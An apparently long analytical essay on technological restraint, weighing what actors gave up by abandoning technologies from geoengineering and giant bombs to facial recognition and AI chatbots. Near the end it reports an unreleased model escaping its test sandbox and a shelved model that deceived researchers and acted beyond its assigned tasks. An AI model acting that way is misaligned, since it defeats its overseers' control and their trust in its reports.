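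The same sorting should affect lists of restraint. Some of the actors that held back probably came to no harm because they chose to give up something they could spare. The reply by Simmons and Hopkins is also somewhat encouraging for advocates of restraint, because it suggests that a public commitment can hold an actor to its course after circumstances change. An actor that makes a unilateral pledge also stakes its reputation, though probably less of it than if it had ratified a treaty.

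### Valuable to whom?

Advocates of restraint can answer the objection by finding clearly valuable technologies that somebody still declined to pursue. The three cases whose value AI Impacts estimated are good candidates. The table gives the totals from AI Impacts' summary page and the group's views on who stood to gain.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who could have captured it |
|---|---|---|
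| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | A large country, perhaps $10 billion a year |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Partly electricity users, partly everyone who breathes cleaner air |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for Covid-19 | Unclear, even for the vaccine makers |

One form of geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the global benefit. But no single actor would receive all of that benefit. A large country's net gain would be on the order of $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself at least as cheaply with dikes, and an oil company would gain so little that its lack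 of interest is unsurprising. A large country may also hope that another will pay for the spraying, since it would enjoy the cooler climate anyway.

AI Impacts assumes that looser regulation would make nuclear electricity in the United States $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Moving a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year. Cleaner air and lower carbon emissions would add to the benefit. But replacing natural gas instead of coal would save almost nothing directly. AI Impacts also uses recent prices and assumes that American companies could build nuclear plants as cheaply as South Korean ones. The estimate doesn't show what American officials thought they were giving up when they tightened the rules in the 1970s.

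Germany's decision in 2011 to close its nuclear plants is a clearer sacrifice, because the plants already existed. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit was about $0.2 billion a year from avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents. These losses are serious, but the financial part is only about 0.1% of Germany's national income.

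Challenge trials can save time because researchers do not have to wait for vaccinated volunteers to catch the disease. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) describes three major efforts to prepare or run such studies in 2020 and 2021. Researchers and ethicists proposed them hoping to speed up a vaccine, so the benefit was already expected at the time. Its size is uncertain: the summary table lists it in the trillions, while AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives "billions or trillions of dollars" and many thousands of lives. Pfizer and Moderna would have gained little of this if they could have sold about as many doses a month or two later.

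The ethics boards that review medical research had even less to gain. As AI Impacts points out, people blame a regulator for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something that would have gone well. A board that refuses a challenge trial may deprive society of large benefits while giving up almost nothing itself. Such refusals are evidence that institutions can block valuable technologies, but only weak evidence that an actor will give up something it would gain from itself.

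AI Impacts isn't sure whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and it considers this the main reason to doubt that they show strong resistance. It adds that some of the benefits would have gone to groups with reason to pursue them. American electricity companies and their customers could have saved tens of billions of dollars a year, and governments spend heavily on public health because improving it is part of their job. These points justify counting some of the value, but the lower figure still seems the safer guide to how strongly any single actor felt tempted.

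### Fusion and electric cars

Some cases fail because the technology may not have been ready. People who want to slow AI sometimes cite fusion power as an example of progress that governments stopped by withholding money. In 1976, American planners set out several possible budgets and warned that the lowest might never lead to a working power plant. By the 1990s the government was spending less than that. But nobody knew whether the larger budgets would have been enough to solve the physics and engineering problems, and cheaper oil in the 1980s had made fusion less attractive. Officials cut the funding mostly to save money, and the project they gave up was unlikely to succeed.

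Electric cars had about the same share of the American market as petrol cars around 1900 and then almost disappeared. Maas attributes this to taste, arguing that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. The obvious alternative explanation is that early batteries were not good enough.

Neither explanation fits the best evidence very well. In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) studied more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942. They report in Scientific American that electric cars were more expensive, but not for their performance, and could travel about 90 miles on a charge in the 1910s. The bigger obstacle was that many Americans had no convenient access to electricity. In *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, Bakker (2021) reports Taalbi and Nielsen's estimate that electric cars might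 have taken 68–79% of the market if the grid had developed twenty years earlier.

The case therefore shows that a promising technology can lose for reasons unrelated to its quality. But it is not an example of restraint under any of the three explanations, because the manufacturers who switched to petrol cars were following their customers, not turning down a profitable product out of caution.

### Sour grapes in hindsight

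Maas answers the low-value objection by arguing that abandoned technologies look worse in hindsight than they did at the time. He writes in Verfassungsblog that when a state turns down an important technology because of its risk or cost, later observers may wrongly assume that it was never viable and that the state would have raced for it if it had been.

People are likely to underestimate the value of an abandoned technology, because technologies usually improve with use and abandoning one prevents the improvements that would have shown its worth. AI Impacts notes that each doubling of nuclear capacity at first lowered the cost of new plants by a roughly constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs directly and also reduced the number of plants from which builders could learn. The high price of a nuclear plant today is partly a result of that restraint,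 so it isn't evidence that little was lost. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but that is hard to show without experiments.

It is hard to judge with confidence whether a neglected technology was worth having. Neural networks, which underlie today's AI systems, may have been delayed by decades, according to Maas, because early hardware and funding favoured a rival approach based on symbols. An observer in 1980 could easily have concluded that researchers had given up nothing of value by neglecting neural networks.

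The reply shows that a technology's present reputation is unreliable, but it does not show that any particular technology was valuable. Some ideas looked useless from the start. Maas's list includes the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and no obvious target would have required it. Distinguishing such cases from real sacrifices requires evidence of what the actor believed when it decided against the technology.

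### Measuring value at the time of the decision

Value forgone has four parts, which a researcher can estimate separately:

value forgone = chance of success × gain to the actor − remaining cost − gain from the best alternative

Every term refers to the actor's own expectations on the day it decided. The gain includes only what the actor could capture, which excludes the trillions in the geoengineering estimate. The best alternative is whatever else the actor could have done with the same money and people. The calculation leaves out money already spent, because the actor could not get it back either way.

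Past spending is the easiest figure to find, but it can be a misleading measure of the value of what was given up. The United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, which in theory could have stayed in the air for days. When President Kennedy cancelled the project in March 1961, he told Congress that the prospect of a militarily useful aircraft was still very remote and that the first experimental flight alone would require at least another $1 billion. By then the country also had long-range missiles that could do much of a bomber's work. The spending shows that officials had once expected a lot from the aircraft, but by 1961 the country gave up little by cancelling it.

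Military requests can overstate the value of a weapon, just as official pessimism can understate it. Many in the Air Force still wanted the aircraft, but a service has little reason to limit its requests when taxpayers pay for the equipment. A request is better evidence of value if the service offers to give up something else to pay for it.

A rival's purchases can show that somebody with money at stake saw value in the technology, but reports of them need checking. In December 1958 *Aviation Week* falsely reported that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear-powered bomber. Internal forecasts are usually the best evidence, especially when they come from people who wouldn't profit from the project or lose their jobs if it ended.

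The American supersonic airliner is a better example of restraint than the nuclear aircraft, because other countries kept developing theirs. Kennedy committed the government to the project in June 1963, a day after Pan American announced that it had taken options on Concorde, the Anglo-French competitor. Congress ended funding for Boeing's aircraft in March 1971, after critics objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Concorde and a Soviet supersonic airliner had both flown by then, and work on them continued.

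| Evidence | What it suggests about value in March 1971 |
|---|---|
| About $1 billion of public money already spent | High hopes in the 1960s, but not necessarily in 1971 |
| An official forecast of about 500 sales by 1990, worth some $20 billion | High value, though the forecast came from the project's supporters |
| A 1969 review by presidential science advisers that recommended ending the funding | Low value |
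| No military requirement | Little value beyond the commercial market and national prestige |
| Reservations by 26 airlines for 122 aircraft | Real interest, though a reservation cost a small fraction of the price |
| Boeing's agreement to pay only about a tenth of the cost of the prototypes | Too little expected profit to justify paying for development alone |

The $20 billion is revenue. At a 10% profit margin, it would have produced $2 billion in profit over about two decades. A one in four chance of selling that well would have made the airliner worth $500 million, and a three in four chance would have made it worth $1.5 billion. Both figures are too high, because they leave out the remaining development cost and the sales the airliner would have taken from Boeing's 747. Boeing's total sales in 1970 alone were more than $3 billion.

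The profit margin and the chances of success are guesses, but no reasonable guess brings the value close to $20 billion. Congress gave up something that many informed people still wanted, but neither the country nor even Boeing depended on it. Its value falls somewhere in the lower middle of a scale from worthless to essential.

Someone scoring the American supersonic airliner today would probably give it the lowest value. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines, and the Soviet supersonic airliner carried passengers for less than a year. Congress did not know this when it ended funding in 1971. The United States came out well largely because the aircraft turned out to be a bad business, so a researcher who uses that fact to set the value forgone counts the outcome twice. If everyone scored value this way, successful restraint would nearly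 always seem to have given up little and failed restraint a lot, and the low-value objection would seem true whatever had happened.

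## Restraint that left no record

Maas thinks the well-known cases make restraint look rarer than it is. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he argues that people remember frightening new weapons and the breakdown of arms control, but rarely remember weapons that were proposed but never built. He says his own survey may undercount cases of restraint because it includes only those with a public record. In other cases, the records may be unclear, or nobody today may realise there was a choice to make.

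Maas is almost certainly right that there are more cases than anyone has listed, but the missing cases could make the record of restraint either better or worse than the lists suggest. Suppose historians know of 40 cases, of which 20 ended well, and another 100 are hidden. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 14% to 86%. He also compares treaties, which are public from the start, with quiet decisions not to build something. A quiet decision that a government later regretted and reversed may be just as easy to forget as one that went well.

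The effect of the missing cases on the success rate therefore depends on how they went missing. For most purposes the useful measure of success is whether the side that held back avoided lasting harm.

### Secret programmes

Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union began exploring them in the early 1940s. The American programme ended in about 1954 and the Soviet one in about 1958. Britain had a programme known to only a handful of officials and scientists, two of whom were Soviet spies. Iraq tested three prototypes in the mid-1980s. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, found that at least three states tested such weapons but found no evidence that any deployed them.

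The records came out slowly and unevenly. A government committee's 1995 report on human radiation experiments made much of the American story public. Soviet documents are in an online library run by Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, but researchers had to know which keywords to search for. They lost access to the British files in 2018 and regained it in 2020, without explanation either time. Some of the international inspectors who had investigated Iraq's weapons remembered little about its radiological programme or had never known the details.

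The American and Soviet radiological weapons programmes may be a hidden case of reciprocated restraint. In The International Security Podcast's *The Little-Known History of Radiological Weapons* (2021), Sarah Bidgood says that Soviet intelligence followed the American programme closely, while the United States seems to have known nothing of the Soviet one. She thinks the perceived American threat helped drive the Soviet effort, which stopped a few years after the American one. If she is right, Moscow matched American restraint without Washington finding out. But the Soviet programme had also lost its main supporters, and the hydrogen bomb had made radiological weapons less useful.

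Secrecy probably hides more successes than failures. If a government abandons a secret weapon and an enemy then uses the same weapon against it, people will ask why the government was unprepared. If nothing happens, the file can stay closed for decades. But the hidden successes may not be impressive. Both superpowers, for example, gave up radiological weapons when they already had nuclear weapons that served them better.

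### Decisions taken before the public heard of the idea

In July 1954 Edward Teller told the General Advisory Committee to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission that his laboratory at Livermore, California, was working on a 10,000-megaton bomb and a 1,000-megaton bomb to set it off. The largest American test so far had released 15 megatons. The committee's *Minutes, Forty-first Meeting of the General Advisory Committee* (1954) record the members' reactions. One member was shocked and said the bomb would contaminate the earth. Another wondered how much of the laboratory's effort was going into it. The chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi, dismissed the talk as an advertising stunt. At the same meeting the committee agreed to keep its minutes even from the Commission's staff, so that members could speak freely.

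The minutes are now public, with deletions, but most of Teller's testimony is still secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *The possibility of bigger bangs* (Wellerstein, 2021) that he reconstructed the wider history of giant bombs by comparing copies of documents that censors had cut in different places and by following code names between files. His view of Teller's proposal changed. *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) suggested that Rabi had perhaps been right not to take it too seriously. In *An unearthly spectacle*, Wellerstein (2021) says that Rabi was wrong, because Livermore worked on the smaller bomb for several more years and planned to test a prototype in 1956. The test never took place. Wellerstein doesn't report who stopped it or why, so it is unclear whether anybody held back or interest in the idea faded.

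A smaller bomb is a clearer case of restraint. In 1957 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bomber force, made a 60-megaton bomb its top priority. President Eisenhower asked for a study, which concluded that developing the bomb was probably "not appropriate", largely because of the bad publicity it would bring. His limit on the total yield of the 1958 tests then ruled out testing it. The limit did not bind the Soviet Union, which tested a 50-megaton bomb in October 1961. The White House responded that it had considered such weapons several years earlier and found that they offered no essential military capability. In private, officials took up the idea again, and in March 1963 the Pentagon formally asked for a very large bomb, but that year's treaty against atmospheric testing made it impractical to test one.

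The Soviet Union had also shelved a giant bomb. In the autumn of 1956 its scientists had a weapon of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons ready to test, but officials postponed the test because they could not predict the blast and fallout. In 1958 the government decided to dismantle the bomb but kept the casing. Three years later weapons designers found the casing and built the 50-megaton bomb to fit inside it. Russian memoirs and official histories describe the case. Without them, nobody abroad could have recorded that the Soviet Union had held back before it built the later bomb.

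Some restraint involves no clear decision. In April 1959 the US Air Force's leadership considered weapons of up to 1,000 megatons and postponed taking a position. Governments turn down or neglect far more ideas than they later regret passing up, so unannounced choices of this kind are also mostly successes, although many would not count as restraint.

### Quiet companies and lost archives

A company that drops a product before announcing it has little reason to tell anyone. If the company prospers, the decision may survive only in an internal memo. If a competitor launches the same product and takes the market, shareholders and journalists will want to know what went wrong. Among companies that survive, the restraint missing from the record should therefore be mostly successful. Companies can lose records even of products they sell. In a later essay, *Technically Lost*, Maas notes that McDonald's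 lost the recipe for its special sauce after changing it in 1991 and had to reconstruct it with a supplier in 2004.

When a company closes or a state falls, its archives often disappear too. Restraint may have contributed to the collapse, so the missing records are probably mainly of failures, which makes restraint look safer than it was. Other people recorded what happened to Carthage and the Moriori because it was so terrible, but historians are unlikely to write about a small firm that held back and went bankrupt. Losses of written records can be enormous; according to *Technically Lost*, perhaps 98–99% of ancient Greek and Roman literature has vanished.

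Collapse can also open archives. Russians published many of the memoirs and histories of the Soviet weapons programme as the Cold War ended. And a state that survives can destroy its own files. In 1959 the physicist Leonard Reiffel studied the possibility of setting off a nuclear device on or near the Moon for the US Air Force. The National Security Archive, an American group that publishes declassified documents, says the main purpose was to impress the world. The Air Force dropped the idea. The Week's *Why the U.S. wanted to nuke the moon during the Cold War* reports that the project's plans were all destroyed in 1987. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who had worked on the project, mentioned it in a fellowship application. The public learned of it because a biographer found that application in the 1990s, and probably nobody would have looked if Sagan had not become famous.

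Restraint can also succeed so completely that later generations do not know there was an alternative, and this kind of forgetting hides only successes. Maas calls lost technologies that nobody remembers "dark matter". He cannot give an example, but he comes close with a medieval Middle Eastern printing industry that used cast tin plates and was forgotten until scholars recently rediscovered it. The industry may not have ended through restraint, but its history shows that a whole industry can be forgotten. Scholars may add to the problem by studying the rise of technologies more than their fall, which the essay collection *Technologies in Decline* calls an "innovation bias". Still, an advocate of restraint can imagine any number of forgotten successes, because nobody can check them.

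### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Two lists made independently can give a rough idea of how many cases are on neither. If the first list has n1 cases, the second has n2, and m cases appear on both, then

total ≈ n1·n2/m

Suppose two lists of restraint cases have 20 and 30 entries, with 6 in common. The first list contains 6 of the 30 cases on the second, or 20%. If the second list is a fair sample of all cases, the first should also contain about 20% of the total, so its 20 cases imply a total of about 100. Together the lists name 44 different cases, so about 56 are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

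Applying this to AI Impacts and Maas requires a rule for what counts as a match. AI Impacts lists 17 entries, and Maas's published essay names 22 cases, counting all the abandoned nuclear weapons programmes as one. The table shows three possible rules, each of which allows an entry to match only once.

| Matching rule | Matches | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists name the same project | 1 | 374 |
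| A broad entry on one list may also match a specific case on the other | 3 | 125 |
| Related technologies may match too | 4 | 94 |

Excalibur, a proposed missile defence laser powered by a nuclear explosion, is the only project that both lists name. The second rule also matches AI Impacts' entry for "various weapons" with the abandoned nuclear programmes, and its "AI winters" with an American military project on machine intelligence that ended in the early 1990s. The third rule adds a match between geoengineering and wartime weather control. Three reasonable readers could therefore get totals that differ by a factor of four. Two of the totals are smaller than Maas's longer list of about 160 candidates, though many of those may not qualify.

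Even with a perfect matching rule, the estimate would be too low because both lists favor famous cases. Imagine 100 real cases, of which 20 are famous and 80 obscure. Each list has a 60% chance of including any given famous case and a 5% chance of including any given obscure one. On average, each list will have 16 cases, and about 7.4 will appear on both, nearly all of them famous. The formula then gives a total of about 35 instead of 100. Cases so secret that no compiler could have found them do not affect the estimate, whether there are ten of them or a thousand.

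The estimated total would also be too low if the compilers copied from each other, because copying adds matches. AI Impacts last edited its page in October 2023, more than a year after Maas's essay appeared, so it may have borrowed from the essay.

Different definitions, by contrast, make the estimate too high. AI Impacts looks for technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue, while Maas includes the flying shuttle, which nobody had thought of. A case that qualifies for only one list can't appear on both. If half the cases on each list in the earlier example were ineligible for the other, the correct calculation would use 10 and 15 cases instead of 20 and 30, and with the same 6 matches the total would fall from 100 to 25. The estimates for AI Impacts and Maas contain both errors, and there is no way to tell from the lists which is larger.

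Finding how often restraint succeeds would require separate estimates of successes and failures, not just an accurate total. Suppose the lists of 20 and 30 contain 12 and 18 successes, with 5 in common, and 8 and 12 failures, with 1 in common. Of the 44 different cases on the lists, 25 are successes, or 57%. The formula implies about 43 successes and 96 failures in all, a success rate of only 31%. But if a second failure appeared on both lists, the estimated number of failures would halve to 48 and the success rate would rise to 47%, so the estimate is too sensitive to a single match to be reliable. AI Impacts and Maas do not provide enough information for even this calculation, because neither consistently records how the actors fared.

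### The direction of the bias

The direction of the bias also depends on what counts as success. A rival that doesn't know about a decision to hold back cannot deliberately respond to it. Most secret restraint therefore counts as ignored, even when it does no harm to the side that held back. The table shows how each kind of disappearance probably affects the success rate among the visible cases.

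| How cases disappear | Success means no lasting harm | Success means the rival reciprocated |
|---|---|---|
| Secret programmes | Rate looks too low | Rate looks too high |
| Decisions before any public proposal | Rate looks too low | Rate looks too high |
| Products that firms quietly drop | Rate looks too low | Rate looks too high |
| Archives lost in a collapse | Rate looks too high | Unclear |
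| Alternatives that everyone has forgotten | Rate looks too low | Rate looks too low |

Four of the five rows in the middle column support Maas's suspicion, but nobody knows how many cases belong in each row. If most of the missing cases are bankrupt firms, they could outweigh everything else. The obscure cases that historians have recovered do not settle the matter either. States seem to have given up radiological weapons, the American 60-megaton bomb and the Moon explosion without lasting harm, but historians know of these cases mainly because the states kept records or participants talked. They are a biased sample of the hidden cases, and most involved giving up little.

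The recorded number of cases is therefore almost certainly too low, but the present evidence is not enough to tell whether the recorded success rate is too low or too high. Weapons that large states secretly considered and dropped are a partial exception, because the missing cases there were probably mostly harmless, and finding more of them would raise the overall success rate.

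## Companies that held back while rivals went on

Before events prove a company right to have held back, its customers can leave, a competitor can buy it, or its owners can replace the person who made the decision. States face similar pressures, but a state rarely ceases to exist because it gave up a weapon. Nobody has measured how much the loss of such companies distorts the record of restraint, but economists have measured a similar distortion in data on investment funds.

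### What closed funds do to an average

Fund managers tend to close funds that perform badly or merge them into better ones, so a list of the funds on sale today leaves out many of the worst records. Burton Malkiel, an economist at Princeton, measured the effect in *Returns from Investing in Equity Mutual Funds 1971 to 1991* (1995), using data from Lipper, a company that tracks funds. The data covered the general share funds open to the American public in each year, including those that later disappeared. From 1982 to 1991 all the funds averaged a return of 15.7% a year, while those that survived to the end of the period averaged 17.1%.

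The S&P 500 index of large American companies returned 17.5% a year over the same decade. Surviving funds alone trailed that return by about 0.4 percentage points a year. When the missing funds are included, professional managers trailed it by 1.8 points. The survivorship bias of 1.4 points therefore hid more than three-quarters of the shortfall.

The bias also grows with the length of the sample. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), Mark Carhart and three colleagues studied American share funds from 1962 onwards and found a bias of 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples, but 1 point a year in samples longer than fifteen years. Funds tend to close after several bad years, so a short sample misses few of them.

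A fund that closes has usually done badly by any standard, but an investor who shows restraint by staying out of a bubble can do badly for years because they were right too early. If such investors drop out of the record, it loses their warnings too.

### Investors who were right too early

Tony Dye ran investments at Phillips & Drew, a London firm that managed pension money. From the mid-1990s he thought shares were overpriced, so he held large amounts of cash and largely avoided technology companies. Prices kept rising. The firm fell towards the bottom of the industry's rankings, and clients moved their money elsewhere. Dye left in early March 2000. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked on 10 March, and the main London index lost about half its value between the end of 1999 and early 2003.

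Julian Robertson's hedge fund firm, Tiger Management, avoided technology shares during the late-1990s boom. Tiger managed about $22 billion in 1998, but losses and withdrawals had reduced this to about $6 billion by 30 March 2000, when Robertson announced that he was closing it. He told investors that he could not make sense of the market. By October 2002 the Nasdaq had fallen 78% from its peak. Avoiding technology shares was not Tiger's only problem, because it had also lost heavily on the Japanese yen and on a large stake in an airline.

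Investors who suspected a bubble could still earn more by joining in than by staying out. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel, in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), found that hedge funds held a great deal of technology stock while prices rose and cut their holdings in many companies before those shares fell. Robertson's rivals could have been right about the bubble and still taken his clients.

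People remember Dye and Robertson partly because they were already prominent and partly because the market turned within weeks of their departures. Managers with the same opinions who lost their jobs in 1997 would make a much weaker story, and there may have been many of them.

The best-known cases of caution before the 2008 financial crisis ended better. Ed Clark, chief executive of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, decided in 2005 to leave the complex structured securities business. JPMorgan Chase, under Jamie Dimon, began reducing its exposure to risky American mortgages in late 2006, and it had packaged fewer of them into securities than Citigroup or Merrill Lynch. Large losses across the industry began in 2007, so both banks had to wait only a year or two, and they had plenty of other profitable business in the meantime.

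Michael Burry, the fund manager who bet against mortgage securities, is a different case because he was pursuing a profit rather than declining one. His investors lost patience in 2006 and tried to withdraw. He survived by stopping many of them from doing so until the bet paid off in 2007, whereas Robertson's clients were able to leave.

Differences in how long companies must wait to be proved right can distort the record, even when every company that held back was right. Suppose 100 companies stay out of a dangerous market, and half are proved right after one year and half after five. Each year, a fifth of those still waiting close, are sold or appoint leaders who reverse the decision. On average, 40 of the companies with a one-year wait will still be holding back when they are proved right, but only about 16 of those with a five-year wait. Companies with the shorter wait then make up 71%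 of the visible successes instead of 50%, so a reader will underestimate how long a company has to hold out.

Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, is remembered for choosing not to hold back. In July 2007 he told the *Financial Times* that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company buyouts, which banks were then making on very generous terms, though people often apply the remark to mortgages. He later told the official US inquiry into the financial crisis that no bank could credibly have withdrawn from that lending on its own, because its clients would have gone to competitors and many of its bankers would have followed them.

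Dye's experience supports Prince's view that leaving early is damaging. Clark's suggests that a bank could stay out of at least one lucrative business and prosper. Taking part did not protect Prince, who resigned in November 2007 after huge losses on mortgage securities. His remark became famous because credit markets seized up a few weeks after he made it, whereas in 2004 it would have sounded like ordinary business sense.

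In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 AI company employees similarly wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone down together.

### Facial recognition

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said in 2011 that the company had built a facial recognition service and withheld it because people could misuse it. In 2018, Google's cloud business said it would not sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the policy questions. Meanwhile, Clearview AI, a start-up founded in 2017, went ahead. By January 2020, according to the *New York Times*, it had copied more than three billion photographs from the internet, and more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its software to identify people.

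IBM left the general facial recognition business in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. That same month, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it, and Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, later extending the suspension indefinitely. Clearview AI kept selling facial recognition to police while these companies held back.

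Clearview had started before most of these decisions and would almost certainly have continued without them, so it mainly ignored the restraint. It may also have exploited the large firms' absence, since police forces might otherwise have chosen a more familiar supplier. But the market those firms gave up seems to have been small. A legal settlement in Illinois gave a 23% stake in Clearview to the people whose faces it had collected. Their lawyers valued the stake at about $52 million, which implies that the whole company was worth about $225 million, slightly more than Google's parent company earned in profit on an average day in 2023.

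Lawsuits and European fines had reduced Clearview's value. The large firms could not have known that value in advance, but they did know about the legal danger. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $550 million, later raised to $650 million, to settle a lawsuit over its use of facial recognition in Illinois. Holding back cost Google and its peers little and may even have saved them money, but it did little for the people whose photographs Clearview had already copied.

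### GPT-2 and Google's chatbots

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. The company published only a small version at first, saying people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), in November.

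In August two researchers from Brown University released a copy of GPT-2 similar in size to the full model, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI's restraint did not stop the technology from spreading, though Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had been building his own copy, decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of such evidence would be equally expected if the delay had given people time to prepare or if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

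OpenAI gave up little by waiting nine months to release the full version of GPT-2. It had no product to sell, and the decision brought it far more attention than an ordinary release would have. The case shows that a laboratory can stagger a release without obvious harm to itself, but it is poor evidence about a laboratory whose income depends on the model.

Google researchers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer helped build Meena, a conversational model that Google described in January 2020, and its successor, LaMDA. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that they wanted to let the public try the chatbot and that executives refused, citing the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both researchers left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

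OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months. At a staff meeting that December, Google's leaders said that a company of its size had more to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave wrong answers. The concern had some basis. When Google showed its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, an advertisement contained a factual error, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

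Google's caution was costly, but it was also partly self-interested, because a chatbot threatened the advertising Google sold beside search results. OpenAI would probably have launched ChatGPT whatever Google did, but it would have gained less if Google had launched first. Google later reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought back its co-founder, Noam Shazeer.

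Google held back its chatbot for two years and still became one of the leading developers again. It could withstand the delay because search earned tens of billions of dollars a year and its founders controlled most of the votes, so impatient shareholders could not remove them. A small company that held back the same chatbot for as long might have failed.

### OpenAI's pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

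In August 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and moved resources to safety work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company tests software. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic delayed training in September for a similar reason. When a company stops work after an accident, the pause is partly repair and partly restraint. How much of OpenAI's pause was restraint depends on how long it lasted after the company had fixed the fault.

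Outsiders could not easily tell why development had slowed. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) observed that the leading companies seemed to have paused without any formal agreement. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. Companies use many of the same chips to train models and serve customers, so one that is short of computing power may give up less by postponing a training run. However, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the shift towards safety would have a cost.

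On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that OpenAI had planned an October launch and that people expected a major improvement, especially on work without human help.

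The cancellation was mostly quality control. An assistant that lies to its user and opens applications without permission is a defective product, so even a company with no interest in the wider dangers of AI would have had reasons to hold it back. OpenAI also had other models to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two other GPT-6 models a week before the cancellation. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in his newsletter *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI therefore gave up roughly a month or two of sales of a better model, minus whatever the faults would have cost it.

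The decision probably also involved some real restraint. Customers do not notice every deception, and a less careful company might have released the model and fixed it later. Separating the two motives would require knowing whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a test that mattered to buyers or one that mattered mainly to everyone else. Meanwhile, rivals kept releasing models. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October.

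### The hacking skills Moonshot removed

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro but limited its hacking ability. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would be less useful to criminals. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

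Very few other cases of restraint come with such a direct measurement of what the actor gave up. The company lost a working ability to find and test security weaknesses, which security firms pay for, but the loss was small. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on an index of general progress, so removing the data had evidently not ruined the product.

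Kimi K3.1 Pro is a modest example of restraint that required a sacrifice, but nobody yet knows whether it made anyone safer. A model that scores 81% can still do much of what a model scoring 90.5% can do. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so other people can train the missing knowledge back in, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies. It is also too early to know whether customers who want hacking skills will move to rivals whose models still have them.

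### Anthropic's refusals and a pledge it dropped

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has both delayed work and turned down business. It asked the Pentagon to promise in writing not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, according to 虎嗅网's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), a profile on a Chinese business news site. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

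The contract was worth at most about 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The larger risk came from the Pentagon's threat to label the company a danger to its supply chain, which could have driven away other customers. Anthropic refused anyway, which makes this a case of costly restraint. Its annualized revenue has since risen above $60 billion, but that growth is weak evidence of how large the risk looked beforehand.

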